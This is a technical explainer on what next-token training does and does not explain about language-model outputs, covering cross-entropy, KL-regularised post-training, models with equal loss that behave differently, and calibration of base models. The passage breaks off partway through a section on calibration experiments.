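# What next-token prediction explains about language-model outputs, and what it does not

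## What next-token training asks of a model, and how to tell whether it explains a behaviour

A large language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. Developers build the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts a neural network's parameters so that it better predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then uses chosen examples and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant.

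Next-token prediction explains some of a language model's behaviours but not others. Because models are first trained to predict the next token, people use "it is only predicting the next token" to explain almost anything a model writes, from confident errors to verbal tics. The explanation is empty when the same training would have fitted the opposite behaviour just as well. To tell which behaviours it does explain, we need to state precisely what the training rewards and have a way to check what follows from that.

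### Tokens, the chain rule and the loss

Models handle text as tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or white space, as Sebastian Raschka explains in an introduction to next-token training. Developers usually build the list of tokens with byte-pair encoding, a compression method that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives a small example in which the string abcababc becomes dcddc when d replaces ab, and then ede when e replaces dc. On real text, the method produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, in which most common words have their own token.

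Write a text x as a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The probability of the whole text then splits into a product of predictions of single tokens:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … = ∏ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any sequence whatever; it assumes nothing about language.

The text supplies the right answers for training, so nobody has to label it. A chunk of five tokens gives four training examples, in which the model predicts the second token from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. At each position, the network returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss at that position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.605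 nats. Training lowers the average of these losses over the corpus, which is called the cross-entropy loss. By the chain rule of probability, the losses along a text add up to minus the log of the probability of the whole text, so lowering the next-token loss also makes whole texts from the corpus more probable under the model.

Suppose that in some corpus the words "The capital of France is" continue with "Paris" 90% of the time, "a" 7% of the time (as in "a city of two million people") and "located" 3% of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.386 nats. A model that gives "Paris" 0.99 and each of the others 0.005 has a slightly lower loss when "Paris" comes next, but a loss of 5.3 nats when it doesn't, for an average of 0.539. Spreading the probability too evenly also raises the loss, and probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give an average of 0.621.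 Moving one percentage point from "Paris" to "a" in the overconfident prediction lowers its average loss to 0.471, and changes like this can keep lowering the loss until the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data.

This holds in general because the loss is the sum of two parts. The first is the entropy of the data, the uncertainty that a perfect predictor would still have, which is 0.386 nats here. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between the data's probabilities and the model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two agree. For the overconfident model it is 0.153 nats. No model can change the entropy of the data, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the divergence.

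The model does best by matching the frequencies because the loss is logarithmic. If the developers had instead rewarded the model in proportion to the probability it put on the true token, the best policy would have been to put all the probability on "Paris", the most likely token. Predicting the next token in a looser sense is therefore not enough to make a model match the frequencies. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. There are many such rules, but Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that only the logarithmic rule depends solely on the probability of what actually occurred. This is convenient when there are too many possible texts to enumerate.

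If 90% of the corpus's authors had believed that the capital of France was Lyon, and everything else stayed the same, the best model would assign "Lyon" a probability of 0.9, and its loss would again be 0.386 nats. The loss measures how well the model predicts the text, not whether the text is true. Raschka makes the related point that the objective provides no direct labels for factual correctness or helpfulness.

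A well-trained model only approaches this optimum, so it is more accurately called a near-minimiser. Baptista and colleagues' result, that the minimiser reproduces the data's probabilities, assumes that the network can represent those probabilities. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) report that how far a model falls short depends on the context. They trained a small network on text generated from known word statistics, so that they could compare each prediction with the true probabilities. Among contexts that occurred equally often, the model did worse where more continuations were plausible, and it erred by giving probability to words that never follow. They found the same pattern when they compared a model of 1 billion parameters with a sibling of 13 billion, though in that test they had to use the larger model's predictions as a substitute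 for the true probabilities.

### What "next-token prediction" lumps together

The phrase covers at least five separate things, and each of them fixes something different.

| Part | What it is | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | The average cost described above | The target: probabilities that match the data's frequencies, with none at zero for a continuation that occurs |
| Left-to-right factorisation | The order in which the probability of a text splits into predictions | Each token depends only on the tokens before it |
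| Teacher forcing | Training each prediction on the true preceding text | The contexts on which the model practises: all come from the corpus, none from its own output |
| Softmax output | The last step, which turns scores into probabilities | A complete distribution over a set vocabulary, with every token above zero |
| Decoding | The rule that turns probabilities into text | How much the text varies from run to run, and how often improbable tokens appear |

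Developers can change most of these without changing the others. The factorisation is one example. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) compares several prediction tasks on the same text. An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it. BERT, an older model, hides a fixed fraction of the tokens and predicts them from the tokens on both sides. A masked diffusion model does the same but hides anywhere from one token to all of them. All three predict tokens, but only the ordinary language model does next-token prediction.

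Decoding involves no training. If a program always takes the most probable token, the model that gives "Paris" a 90% probability will write "Paris" every time, and a reader who sees only the output will think the model is certain. Lowering a common setting called temperature has a similar but milder effect. At a temperature of 0.5, the program squares the probabilities and rescales them, which raises "Paris" from 90% to about 99%. This produces the same overconfident prediction as in the earlier example, even though the model's own probabilities match the data perfectly.

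Teacher forcing makes training differ from generation. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes how a network learns all the predictions in a text in parallel, because the true text is already there, but has to generate one token at a time. Each generated token joins the context, so the model works from its own output, which pretraining never supplied as context. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) treats this as a discrepancy that better training might reduce. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) object that critics conflate training with generation, and argue that on some tasks teacher forcing fails to produce an accurate predictor in the first place.

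During training, each token is a prediction target once and then serves as context for the tokens after it. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separated these two roles by corrupting tokens in a controlled way. Making a wrong token easier to predict reduced the damage it did as a target but increased the damage it did as context. The loss at a token is therefore not enough to determine what a model learns from it.

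All five parts concern the form of the output, meaning the properties it has regardless of what text the model learned from. They don't determine its content, meaning which fact, word or attitude the model makes likely. By the chain rule, a program that writes one word at a time can reproduce any probability distribution over complete sentences. For example, a writer might compose each sentence in her head before putting anything down, choosing "Paris is lovely" with probability 0.6, "Paris is crowded" with 0.3 and "Rome is crowded" with 0.1. The program starts with "Paris" with probability 0.9 or "Rome" with 0.1, then adds "is". After "Paris is" it writes "lovely" two times in three and "crowded" one time in three, and after "Rome is" it always writes "crowded". Multiplying these probabilities gives each sentence the same probability as the writer does, so nobody could tell from the sentences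 alone whether she or the program had written them.

The same construction works for any distribution over finite texts, whether the texts are true or false, planned or aimless. So producing one token at a time cannot by itself explain why a model outputs one text rather than another. This has two technical qualifications. First, not every token-by-token model defines a distribution over finite texts, because some put part of their probability on texts that never end (*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, lecture-style notes, 2023). Second, a softmax layer cannot represent every distribution. Zucchet and colleagues show that the internal vector feeding it must grow in proportion to the number of equally likely continuations the model has to keep open. This limits how many continuations a model can weigh accurately, but not which ones.

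What a network can express also differs from what it can compute. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* shows that the exact probability of the next token is a sum over every possible continuation of the text, so a perfect next-token predictor would already take all of them into account. A real network has to approximate that sum with limited computation, and where it fails, the cause may be the network or its training rather than the factorisation.

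### What post-training changes

Post-training has two main forms, which relate to the loss quite differently. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue training on examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers. As Baptista and colleagues write it, the objective is identical to that of pretraining, but applied to a different and usually much smaller set of texts. Some developers compute the loss only on the assistant's reply, as Raschka notes, but they use the same loss function at each of those positions as in pretraining. Since only the texts and the choice of positions change, a habit that a model picks up this way is an effect of data.

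Small amounts of instruction data can matter a good deal. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model on text from 1700 to 1913 and then had to teach it to answer questions. They judged that ordinary instruction data would introduce modern language and ideas, even with explicit anachronisms filtered out. So they built every answer from pre-1913 documents, using only words from the source passage and a short list of function words. One of their two instruction sets held just 1,000 single-turn examples.

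Reinforcement learning replaces the loss. The model writes complete responses of its own, a reward function scores them, and training raises the average reward. A penalty discourages the model from straying too far from a reference model, usually the fine-tuned one. In symbols, training maximises

average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

where p is the model in training, p_ref the reference model and β the price of moving away from it. The best possible solution has a simple form:

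p*(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a complete response to the prompt, r(y) is its reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The distribution p* maximises the objective because the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between p and p*, and that divergence is zero when p equals p*. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), physicists know the formula for p* as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026).

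Suppose the three continuations of "The capital of France is" are complete responses, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The reward is 1 for "located" and 0 for the other two. With β at 0.5, the optimal share of "located" rises from 3% to about 19%. At 0.25 it is 63%, and at 0.1 it is above 99%. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that as β goes to zero, the model concentrates on the responses with the highest reward among those to which the reference model gives nonzero probability.

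Two features of the formula help trace a behaviour to its source. Responses with equal rewards keep their old proportions, so "Paris" and "a" remain at 90 to 7 however much "located" gains, and that ratio still comes from pretraining. A response that had zero probability under the reference model stays at zero under any finite reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) therefore treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. In practice, training only approximates this optimum, using a limited sample of responses.

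After reinforcement learning, the model still returns a softmax distribution and writes from left to right. But the 63% probability it gives "located" is not a corpus frequency. If the reward has made a behaviour more likely in this way, an explanation of that behaviour has to include the reward.

### A test, and three kinds of evidence

Cognitive scientists have long explained systems by the problems that shaped them. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied this strategy to language models, dividing the problem into the training task, the distribution of training text and the network's architecture. They did not expect the strategy to explain every property of a model. They set instruction tuning aside because they conjectured that next-word prediction, a much longer phase of training, does more to shape a model's basic nature. A stricter criterion is useful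 for claims that the training objective in particular is responsible for a behaviour.

A property follows from the objective if all models with near-minimal loss on a large and varied corpus of real writing share it, whichever such corpus is used. If these models have the property only when the corpus has certain features, it follows from the objective and the data together. Otherwise, the architecture, the course of training, a later reward or the decoding rule must explain it.

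If a model spreads probability over "Paris", "a" and "located" in some proportion where the corpus does, that behaviour passes the strict version of the test. A preference for "Paris" over "Lyon" passes only if the explanation also includes the training data, which is partly chosen by developers. Baptista and colleagues define the ideal distribution by all the text on Earth, then note that developers filter what they collect, remove duplicates and adjust the mixture of prose, code and mathematics, often to suit particular benchmarks.

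A model can be near the minimum loss and still predict badly in rare contexts, because the loss is an average over all positions. Suppose the phrase about France makes up one in a million of the positions in a corpus. If a model gave "Paris" a probability of only 0.01, its loss there would be roughly 4 nats too high, but its overall loss would rise by about 0.000004 nats, which a developer wouldn't notice on the loss curve. The objective hardly constrains predictions in rare contexts, though it constrains them tightly in common ones. This is one way models with the same loss can come to behave differently.

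No one can inspect all near-minimisers, so the test has to be applied through experiments. One kind changes the objective and keeps the data. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 left-to-right models and 100 masked diffusion models on the same web text, with the same basic architecture. On 100 million distinct tokens, the left-to-right models were far ahead after a single pass, with a loss of 7.07 against 10.65. After many passes, the best left-to-right model reached 3.71 and then began to overfit, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 and was still improving. The researchers suspected that the single fixed token order explained the difference, so they trained left-to-right models on shuffled versions of each text as well as the original. With 16 orders in the mix, most of the gap closed. Quick exhaustion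 of a small corpus is therefore a property of the left-to-right factorisation, not of token prediction in general. The corpora were tiny by commercial standards, so these results don't establish how large the effect is at full scale.

Shao and colleagues ran a similar comparison in which they varied the scoring rule. They replaced the logarithmic score with other strictly proper rules, including the Brier score, which is based on squared errors. The ideal solution is the same under all of these rules, but the models' translations and summaries improved, in some cases substantially. Training with different losses can therefore produce different models even when the losses have the same optimum.

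The converse experiment, which keeps the objective but trains on a corpus with other beliefs, has now been done. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text written before 1931. The project's page, by talkie-lm, also offers a model trained on modern text with the same architecture and training compute, so a difference between the two points to the corpus. Luo and colleagues measured the probability their 1913 model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 historical events, and it was lower for events after the model's cutoff. The probabilities from a modern model, Llama-3.1-8B, varied comparatively little across the centuries.

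The effect applies to style as well as fact. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, the 1930 base model was better than the modern ones at assigning probability to authentic period answers. Some modern models did worse than chance on certain questions because they assigned a higher probability to an answer in modern prose than to the genuine one. Such experiments are less reliable when the corpus contains text from after its cutoff date, though. Luo and colleagues report that the 1930 model correctly names the American president of 1936, so its training data must have included some later text.

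Experiments on training show which part of training a behaviour depends on, but not how the finished model produces it. To study that, researchers change the model's internal activity. Suppose a certain pattern of activity appears whenever the model processes the word "France". An experimenter gives the model the prompt "The capital of France is", replaces that pattern with the one that usually appears for "Italy", and lets the computation continue. If "Rome" becomes the most likely next token, the model was using the pattern to find the capital. If "Paris" remains the most likely, the pattern was present but the model relied on something else for the answer.

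## Models with the same loss that behave differently

A behaviour follows from the training objective only if every model with near-minimal loss shares it. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue that such models can differ in some of the abilities that make language models useful. Even with unlimited training data, two models can have the same loss on new text and still respond differently to certain prompts. Statisticians call such models non-identifiable, because no amount of data from the training distribution could distinguish them.

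### What the KL divergence leaves open

The argument depends on how the KL divergence weighs errors. For data with probabilities p and a model with probabilities q, it is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

where the sum runs over all texts x. The chain rule lets us regroup this sum by context:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) · KL( p(· | c) ‖ q(· | c) )

Here c is any beginning of a text, p(c) is the probability that a text begins that way, and the second factor is the mismatch in predicting the next token after c. If p(c) is zero, the model's predictions after c don't affect its loss. If p(c) is tiny, the mismatch adds very little to the loss, so a model with near-minimal loss can still predict badly in rare contexts.

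Reizinger and colleagues' first case uses an artificial language defined by two rules: each string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. Its strings include ab and aaabbb. Suppose half the strings in a corpus are ab and the other half are aabb. The lowest-loss model always starts with a, then gives a and b equal probability, and that second letter determines the rest of the string. Its loss is 0.693 nats per string.

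The prompt abaa breaks the second rule, so no string in the corpus begins with it. Given this prompt, the model could still obey the first rule by adding bb, which makes three of each letter. It could also stop immediately or keep writing a's. The loss is 0.693 nats in all three cases.

To see what training produces, the researchers trained a small Transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on strings of up to 256 letters. They tested it on all eight-letter prompts that cannot begin a grammatical string, and counted how often the model's completion made the numbers of a's and b's equal. They also trained two other versions with an additional loss on ungrammatical prompts. This loss trained the "adversarial" version to give completions with unequal numbers and the "oracle" version to give completions with equal numbers.

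| Training | Loss on held-out strings | Completions with equal numbers | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9–62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4–100% |

The losses differ by only 0.0024 nats, and nobody could infer from that gap that one model always breaks the rule and another usually keeps it. The adversarial and oracle versions needed extra data, so they show only what is possible at this loss. The ordinary runs are better evidence of what ordinary training is likely to produce. An untrained network scored zero, so the tendency to extend the rule came from training, although the loss did not require it. Reizinger and colleagues attribute it to inductive bias, meaning the tendency of an architecture and training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. The strength of the tendency varied a good deal among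 20 runs that differed only in their random seed.

The second case concerns improbable contexts, since few contexts in natural language are strictly impossible. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. For instance, a model given "Gandhi was Indian" and "Jefferson was American" may complete "Einstein was" with a nationality. Reizinger and colleagues start from a theory by Xie and colleagues (2022), in which each training document has a hidden topic. Under that theory, a model that matches the documents' probabilities exactly will answer correctly once the prompt contains enough examples.

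They then construct a second model that matches the first except on prompts with n examples, where it makes the second most probable answer slightly more probable than the right one. This adds a KL divergence of at most about log 2 times the probability that a document has the form of such a prompt, and that probability shrinks exponentially as n grows. If each further example halved the probability, getting every 20-example prompt wrong would add less than a millionth of a nat.

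Nobody has trained this second model, and ordinary training might never produce it. Real corpora contain many lists, tables and quizzes, so failing to continue a pattern probably raises the loss more on them than on the documents in this theory. The proof still shows that a near-minimal loss does not guarantee in-context learning.

In the third case, two models compute the same function with different parameters, and so can respond differently to fine-tuning. For example, a model that multiplies its input by u · v computes the same function with u = 1 and v = 1 as with u = 10 and v = 0.1. But a small step of gradient descent changes the product in proportion to u² + v², which is 2 for the first model and about 100 for the second. The same new example therefore changes the second model's product about 50 times as much. Comparing the models' outputs before fine-tuning could not reveal this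 difference, because the outputs are identical.

### Experiments with matched losses

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) had already produced such differences in trained networks. They generated their training text from known sources, including a random grammar, so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss and check how close each model came to it. They obtained models with nearly equal loss in three ways: by continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling, by using a larger network, and by adding an objective designed to worsen performance on later tasks without changing the loss.

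The researchers compared the models by training a simple linear classifier on each network's internal vectors. One task was to identify the hidden grammatical category behind part of a sentence. On the grammar's text, where the lowest possible loss was 3.196, a normally trained model of 235 million parameters reached a loss of 3.204 and a spoiled one reached 3.206. Accuracy on one task was 89.9% for the normal model and 83.1% for the spoiled one. On another, it was 49.2% for the normal model and 42.3% for the spoiled one. Larger networks with nearly the same loss also had higher accuracy, by 2.0% to 6.9% depending on the source of the text.

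The researchers also tried a "lookup table" that used the true token probabilities as its internal vectors. Its pretraining loss was perfect, yet it scored only 71.2% and 39.7% on the same two tasks. The trained networks had organised the information so that a linear classifier could use it more easily, which accurate prediction alone did not require.

Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to the optimiser's implicit bias, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others with the same loss. They propose that this bias is towards flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Text is not fully predictable, so even a perfect model has some loss, and each batch of examples keeps moving the parameters. These movements are larger where the loss curves sharply, and their net effect is a slow drift towards flatter solutions.

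A bracket task shows why a flat solution might be more useful. Suppose a network must restore one missing bracket in a balanced string. It can count left and right brackets, or combine many random features that happen to give the correct answer on every balanced string. Both methods have zero loss, but counting also works on unbalanced strings. Liu and colleagues proved that, for a one-layer Transformer, the flattest solution transfers to counting brackets in unbalanced strings after a new output layer is trained on a few examples.

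The evidence for flatness in their larger experiments is correlational. On a third grammar task, the spoiled model had lower accuracy and more than twice the curvature of the normal one. Their proof of the drift covers plain stochastic gradient descent, but they trained the networks with the AdamW optimiser. The models also filled in masked tokens in simplified text, so these results don't directly establish what happens in left-to-right models of real language.

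In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained left-to-right models with AdamW alone and with a modification that favours parameter changes that help with several sources of text at once. At 3 billion parameters, the pretraining loss was 1.606 with AdamW alone and 1.602 with the modification. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, was 44% with AdamW alone and 59% with the modification. The average over eight benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 40.3%, although accuracy on one test of difficult science questions fell by about three points. At 1 billion parameters, the two losses agreed to three decimal places, and the average still rose from 21.9% to 23.6%.

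In the 3-billion-parameter comparison, the modified model's loss was also 0.012 nats lower on a separate corpus. Part of the difference between the models therefore did appear in the loss, but only on text other than the training mixture. Whether two models have equal loss depends on the distribution of text used to measure it.

In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with an optimiser that explicitly searches for flat minima. They reasoned that fine-tuning moves the parameters a short distance, and that the damage to earlier abilities should grow with the square of that distance and with the curvature in that direction. Among 60-million-parameter models with equal pretraining loss, those trained with this optimiser forgot less when fine-tuned to the same level on a new task. The researchers then continued training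 an existing 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, with either this optimiser or the standard one. The version trained with the flat-seeking optimiser forgot 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics, though the researchers had matched the two versions on amount of training, not on loss.

However, flatness may not be the right general explanation. Chen and colleagues attribute their gains instead to how close the final parameters lie to the best parameters for each source of text separately. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that flatness did not reliably predict quality among fine-tuned models with the same loss. Loss did predict quality when it varied, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. Loss is therefore a useful guide to a model's abilities, but models with equal loss can still differ, and researchers have not settled which property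 of the solution explains the difference.

### What equal outputs guarantee

Other results show that models with the same outputs must also have something in common internally. In its last step, a language model turns the context x into a vector f(x) and compares it with a fixed vector g(y) for each token y:

p(y | x) = exp( f(x) · g(y) ) / Σ exp( f(x) · g(y′) )

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, give a version of a theorem by Roeder and colleagues (2021) about models of this form. It assumes that two models have the same vocabulary, use vectors of the same length d, and give the same probability to every token after every context. It also assumes that one of them makes use of all d dimensions, in the sense that its context vectors span the whole space and so do the differences between its token vectors. This is called the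 diversity condition. The theorem then states that a single invertible matrix M turns the second model's context vectors into the first model's:

f(x) = M · f̃(x) for every context x

The reason is that log-ratios of probabilities are linear in f(x). For example, the log of p(Paris | x) / p(Lyon | x) equals f(x) · (g(Paris) − g(Lyon)). With d suitable pairs of tokens, d linear equations determine all d coordinates of f(x). The other model has to satisfy equations with the same log-ratios, so its vectors can differ from the first model's only by a linear transformation.

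So if a linear classifier can tell from one model's final vectors whether a text is in English, another linear classifier can tell from the other model's. Marconato and colleagues extend this result to models with vectors of different lengths. They prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with a given output distribution or in none.

The theorem allows distances and angles between vectors to differ between models, because the matrix M can stretch some directions and shrink others. It covers only the final vector, not the layers that compute it or the parameters, so it is compatible with large differences in fine-tuning. If the diversity condition fails, any part of a vector that never affects a probability can take any value. Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers regularly find more parallel structure in trained models than their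 general theorem guarantees, which suggests that architecture or training contributes to it.

The assumption of exactly equal outputs matters most. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation relates their vectors. Suppose both models give "Paris" a probability of 0.999999. One gives "Lyon" 99% of the remainder and "banana" 1%, and the other does the reverse. The KL divergence is less than 0.00001 nats, but the log-ratio of "Lyon" to "banana" is 4.6 in one model and −4.6 in the other, and the final vectors have to reflect these log-ratios. Liu and colleagues' models had close but not identical outputs, so they could give different results with linear classifiers without contradicting the theorem.

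Nielsen and colleagues also found that image classifiers with similar accuracy had substantially different internal vectors. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were more alike. Large language models may therefore resemble one another more than the loss requires, but that extra similarity would come from the networks and their training.

Stronger guarantees depend on assumptions about the text as well as on the training objective. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that hidden concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generate both the context and the next token, and that the text nearly determines those concepts. Under further conditions, a model's final vector is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the context.

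### Common and rare contexts

A low loss guarantees less about rare tokens than about common ones. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves that a model that predicts accurately gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar contexts, up to an error of √(ε/p). Here ε is the overall prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer of the two tokens. If ε is 0.0001 and the rarer token makes up 1% of the text, the error is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the token occurs once in 100,000 tokens, the bound is above 3, so it places no useful limit on the error.

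The regrouped formula for the KL divergence gives a similar limit on behaviour. No context can contribute a negative amount, so if a model's average loss is ε above the minimum, its average excess loss on any kind of context that makes up a share s of the positions is at most ε/s. If ε is 0.02 nats and a kind of context makes up a fifth of all positions, the average excess there is at most 0.1 nats, so the model's predictions must be close to the data's frequencies in most such contexts. For a context as rare as the earlier phrase about France, which occurs at one position in a million, the limit is 20,000 nats, which is too high to exclude any realistic prediction.

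The relevant frequency is usually that of a kind of context, because almost every long passage is new word for word. English sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject are common, even if each one occurs only once, so a model whose loss is close to the minimum has to get agreement right most of the time. The loss hardly constrains what the same model does with thirty worked examples in an invented notation, or with a conversation unlike any in its corpus. Its behaviour there depends on how it generalises from more common text, which can vary with the architecture, the optimiser and even the random seed.

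## Why base models give calibrated answers

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Base models are close to calibrated on many kinds of question, although nobody trains them to assess their own answers. The training objective explains much, but not all, of this calibration.

For single tokens, calibration follows from the loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) adds the condition that the training data be representative of the task.

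Calibration is a weaker property than accurate prediction. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is calibrated but does not distinguish wet days from dry ones. A weak model can therefore be as well calibrated as a strong one.

Multiple-choice questions allow a direct check of calibration because the whole answer is a single letter. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a set of such questions from 57 disciplines. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after predictions are grouped by confidence. The error was between 0.04 and 0.10 (4 to 10 percentage points) for the base models, and between 0.11 and 0.42 for the instruction-tuned versions in their usual chat format.

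### From tokens to meanings

A model can phrase its answer to an open question in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", so no single token probability measures its confidence that the capital is Paris. The probability that it starts with "It's", for example, mostly reflects how it tends to phrase answers.

Calibrated tokens don't guarantee calibrated meanings, because token calibration is an average over all kinds of positions. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 equally often to commas and to the first words of answers. If the commas come next 80% of the time and the answer words 60% of the time, the model's tokens are calibrated overall even though its answers are overconfident.

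Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define confidence in a meaning with a function B that sorts responses into groups. All the ways of answering "Paris" go into one group, and all the ways of answering "Rome" into another. The probability of a group k is the sum over the responses in it:

π(k) = Σ p(z | x), over all responses z with B(z) = k

The model's semantic confidence on a question is the probability of its most likely group of answers with the same meaning. The model is semantically calibrated if, among the questions on which this confidence is 70%, the most likely answer is right 70% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels.

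There are too many possible responses to add up, so the researchers sampled 50 per question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If 35 of the 50 mean "Paris", the semantic confidence is 70%. This estimate is slightly too high on average, because the researchers used the same samples to choose the most common answer and to measure its share. If two answers each had a 50% probability, the more frequent one would still make up about 56% of the 50 samples on average. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this bias by choosing the answer with half the samples and measuring its share in the other half.

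### What a miscalibrated model could gain

Suppose that on a certain set of questions a model is 70% confident and 60% right. Leaving aside the choice of words, its average loss on these questions is

−0.6 · ln 0.7 − 0.4 · ln 0.3 = 0.696 nats

If it lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would be

−0.6 · ln 0.6 − 0.4 · ln 0.4 = 0.673 nats

The correction reduces the average loss by the same amount however the answers are phrased. It multiplies the probability of every response in the top group by 6/7, and of every other response by 4/3. This raises the loss by 0.154 nats when the top answer is right and lowers it by 0.288 nats when it is wrong. With the top answer right 60% of the time, the loss falls by an average of 0.023 nats per question.

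Nakkiran and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this example. They consider corrections that multiply the probability of every response in the top group by a factor e^w and then rescale, where w may depend only on the model's confidence. A model is locally loss-optimal for these corrections if none of them would lower its loss. They prove that, for any grouping function B, a model is semantically calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal.

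The reason is that a small correction w changes the average loss by about

w · (confidence − accuracy)

In the example, the difference is 0.1, so a negative w lowers the loss. If confidence equals accuracy, the slope is zero. The loss is convex in w, meaning it curves upwards in both directions, so no larger correction can help.

A model whose loss is close to the minimum could still be badly calibrated on quiz questions, because they are rare in most corpora and so contribute little to the loss. This theorem therefore explains calibration only if we also assume that training finds any improvement the network can easily learn.

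### What the network has to predict in advance

The correction applies to complete answers, but the model has to make it one token at a time. Suppose someone asks it for the capital of Australia. It starts with "Canberra" 35% of the time, "Sydney" 15% and "It's" 50%, and after "It's" it writes "Canberra" 70% of the time. Its total confidence in Canberra is 70%. To lower this to 60% without changing how often it uses each phrasing, it has to start with "Canberra" 30% of the time, "Sydney" 20% and "It's" still 50%, and after "It's" write "Canberra" only 60% of the time.

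Nakkiran and colleagues derive a rule for such changes. The new probability of each token is proportional to

old probability · (1 + (e^w − 1) · g)

where g is the probability that the response will end up in the top group if this token comes next. In the example, e^w is 0.643, and g is 1 for "Canberra", 0 for "Sydney" and 0.7 for "It's". The rule multiplies their probabilities by 0.643, 1 and 0.75, and rescaling then gives 30%, 20% and 50%.

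To apply the rule at the first token, the model must already have estimated its overall confidence and where each possible opening leads. Calibration therefore depends on whether the model can predict, before it starts answering, how likely it is to give each answer, and it doesn't have to identify the correct one.

Two steps of this account have been proved. Calibration is equivalent to local loss optimality, and a network with access to these estimates needs only a small additional circuit to make the correction. The existence of such a circuit does not guarantee that training will find it, so Nakkiran and colleagues conjecture that pretraining leaves no error that the network could easily learn to correct. They cite a similar but weaker theorem, proved by Błasiok and colleagues in 2024. Their overall prediction is that base models are calibrated wherever they can easily predict the distribution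 of their own answers. This is also a conjecture, so the case for it depends on experiments.

### The experiment

The researchers tested base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The questions were mathematics problems from GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Five worked examples in the prompt showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after writing out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought reasoning). The researchers used chain-of-thought reasoning only for the mathematics problems. They ran more than 650 evaluations in total.

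Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning. The table gives some of their calibration errors on OpenMathInstruct, which is mostly competition-level problems. An error of 0.02 means confidence and accuracy differ by about two percentage points.

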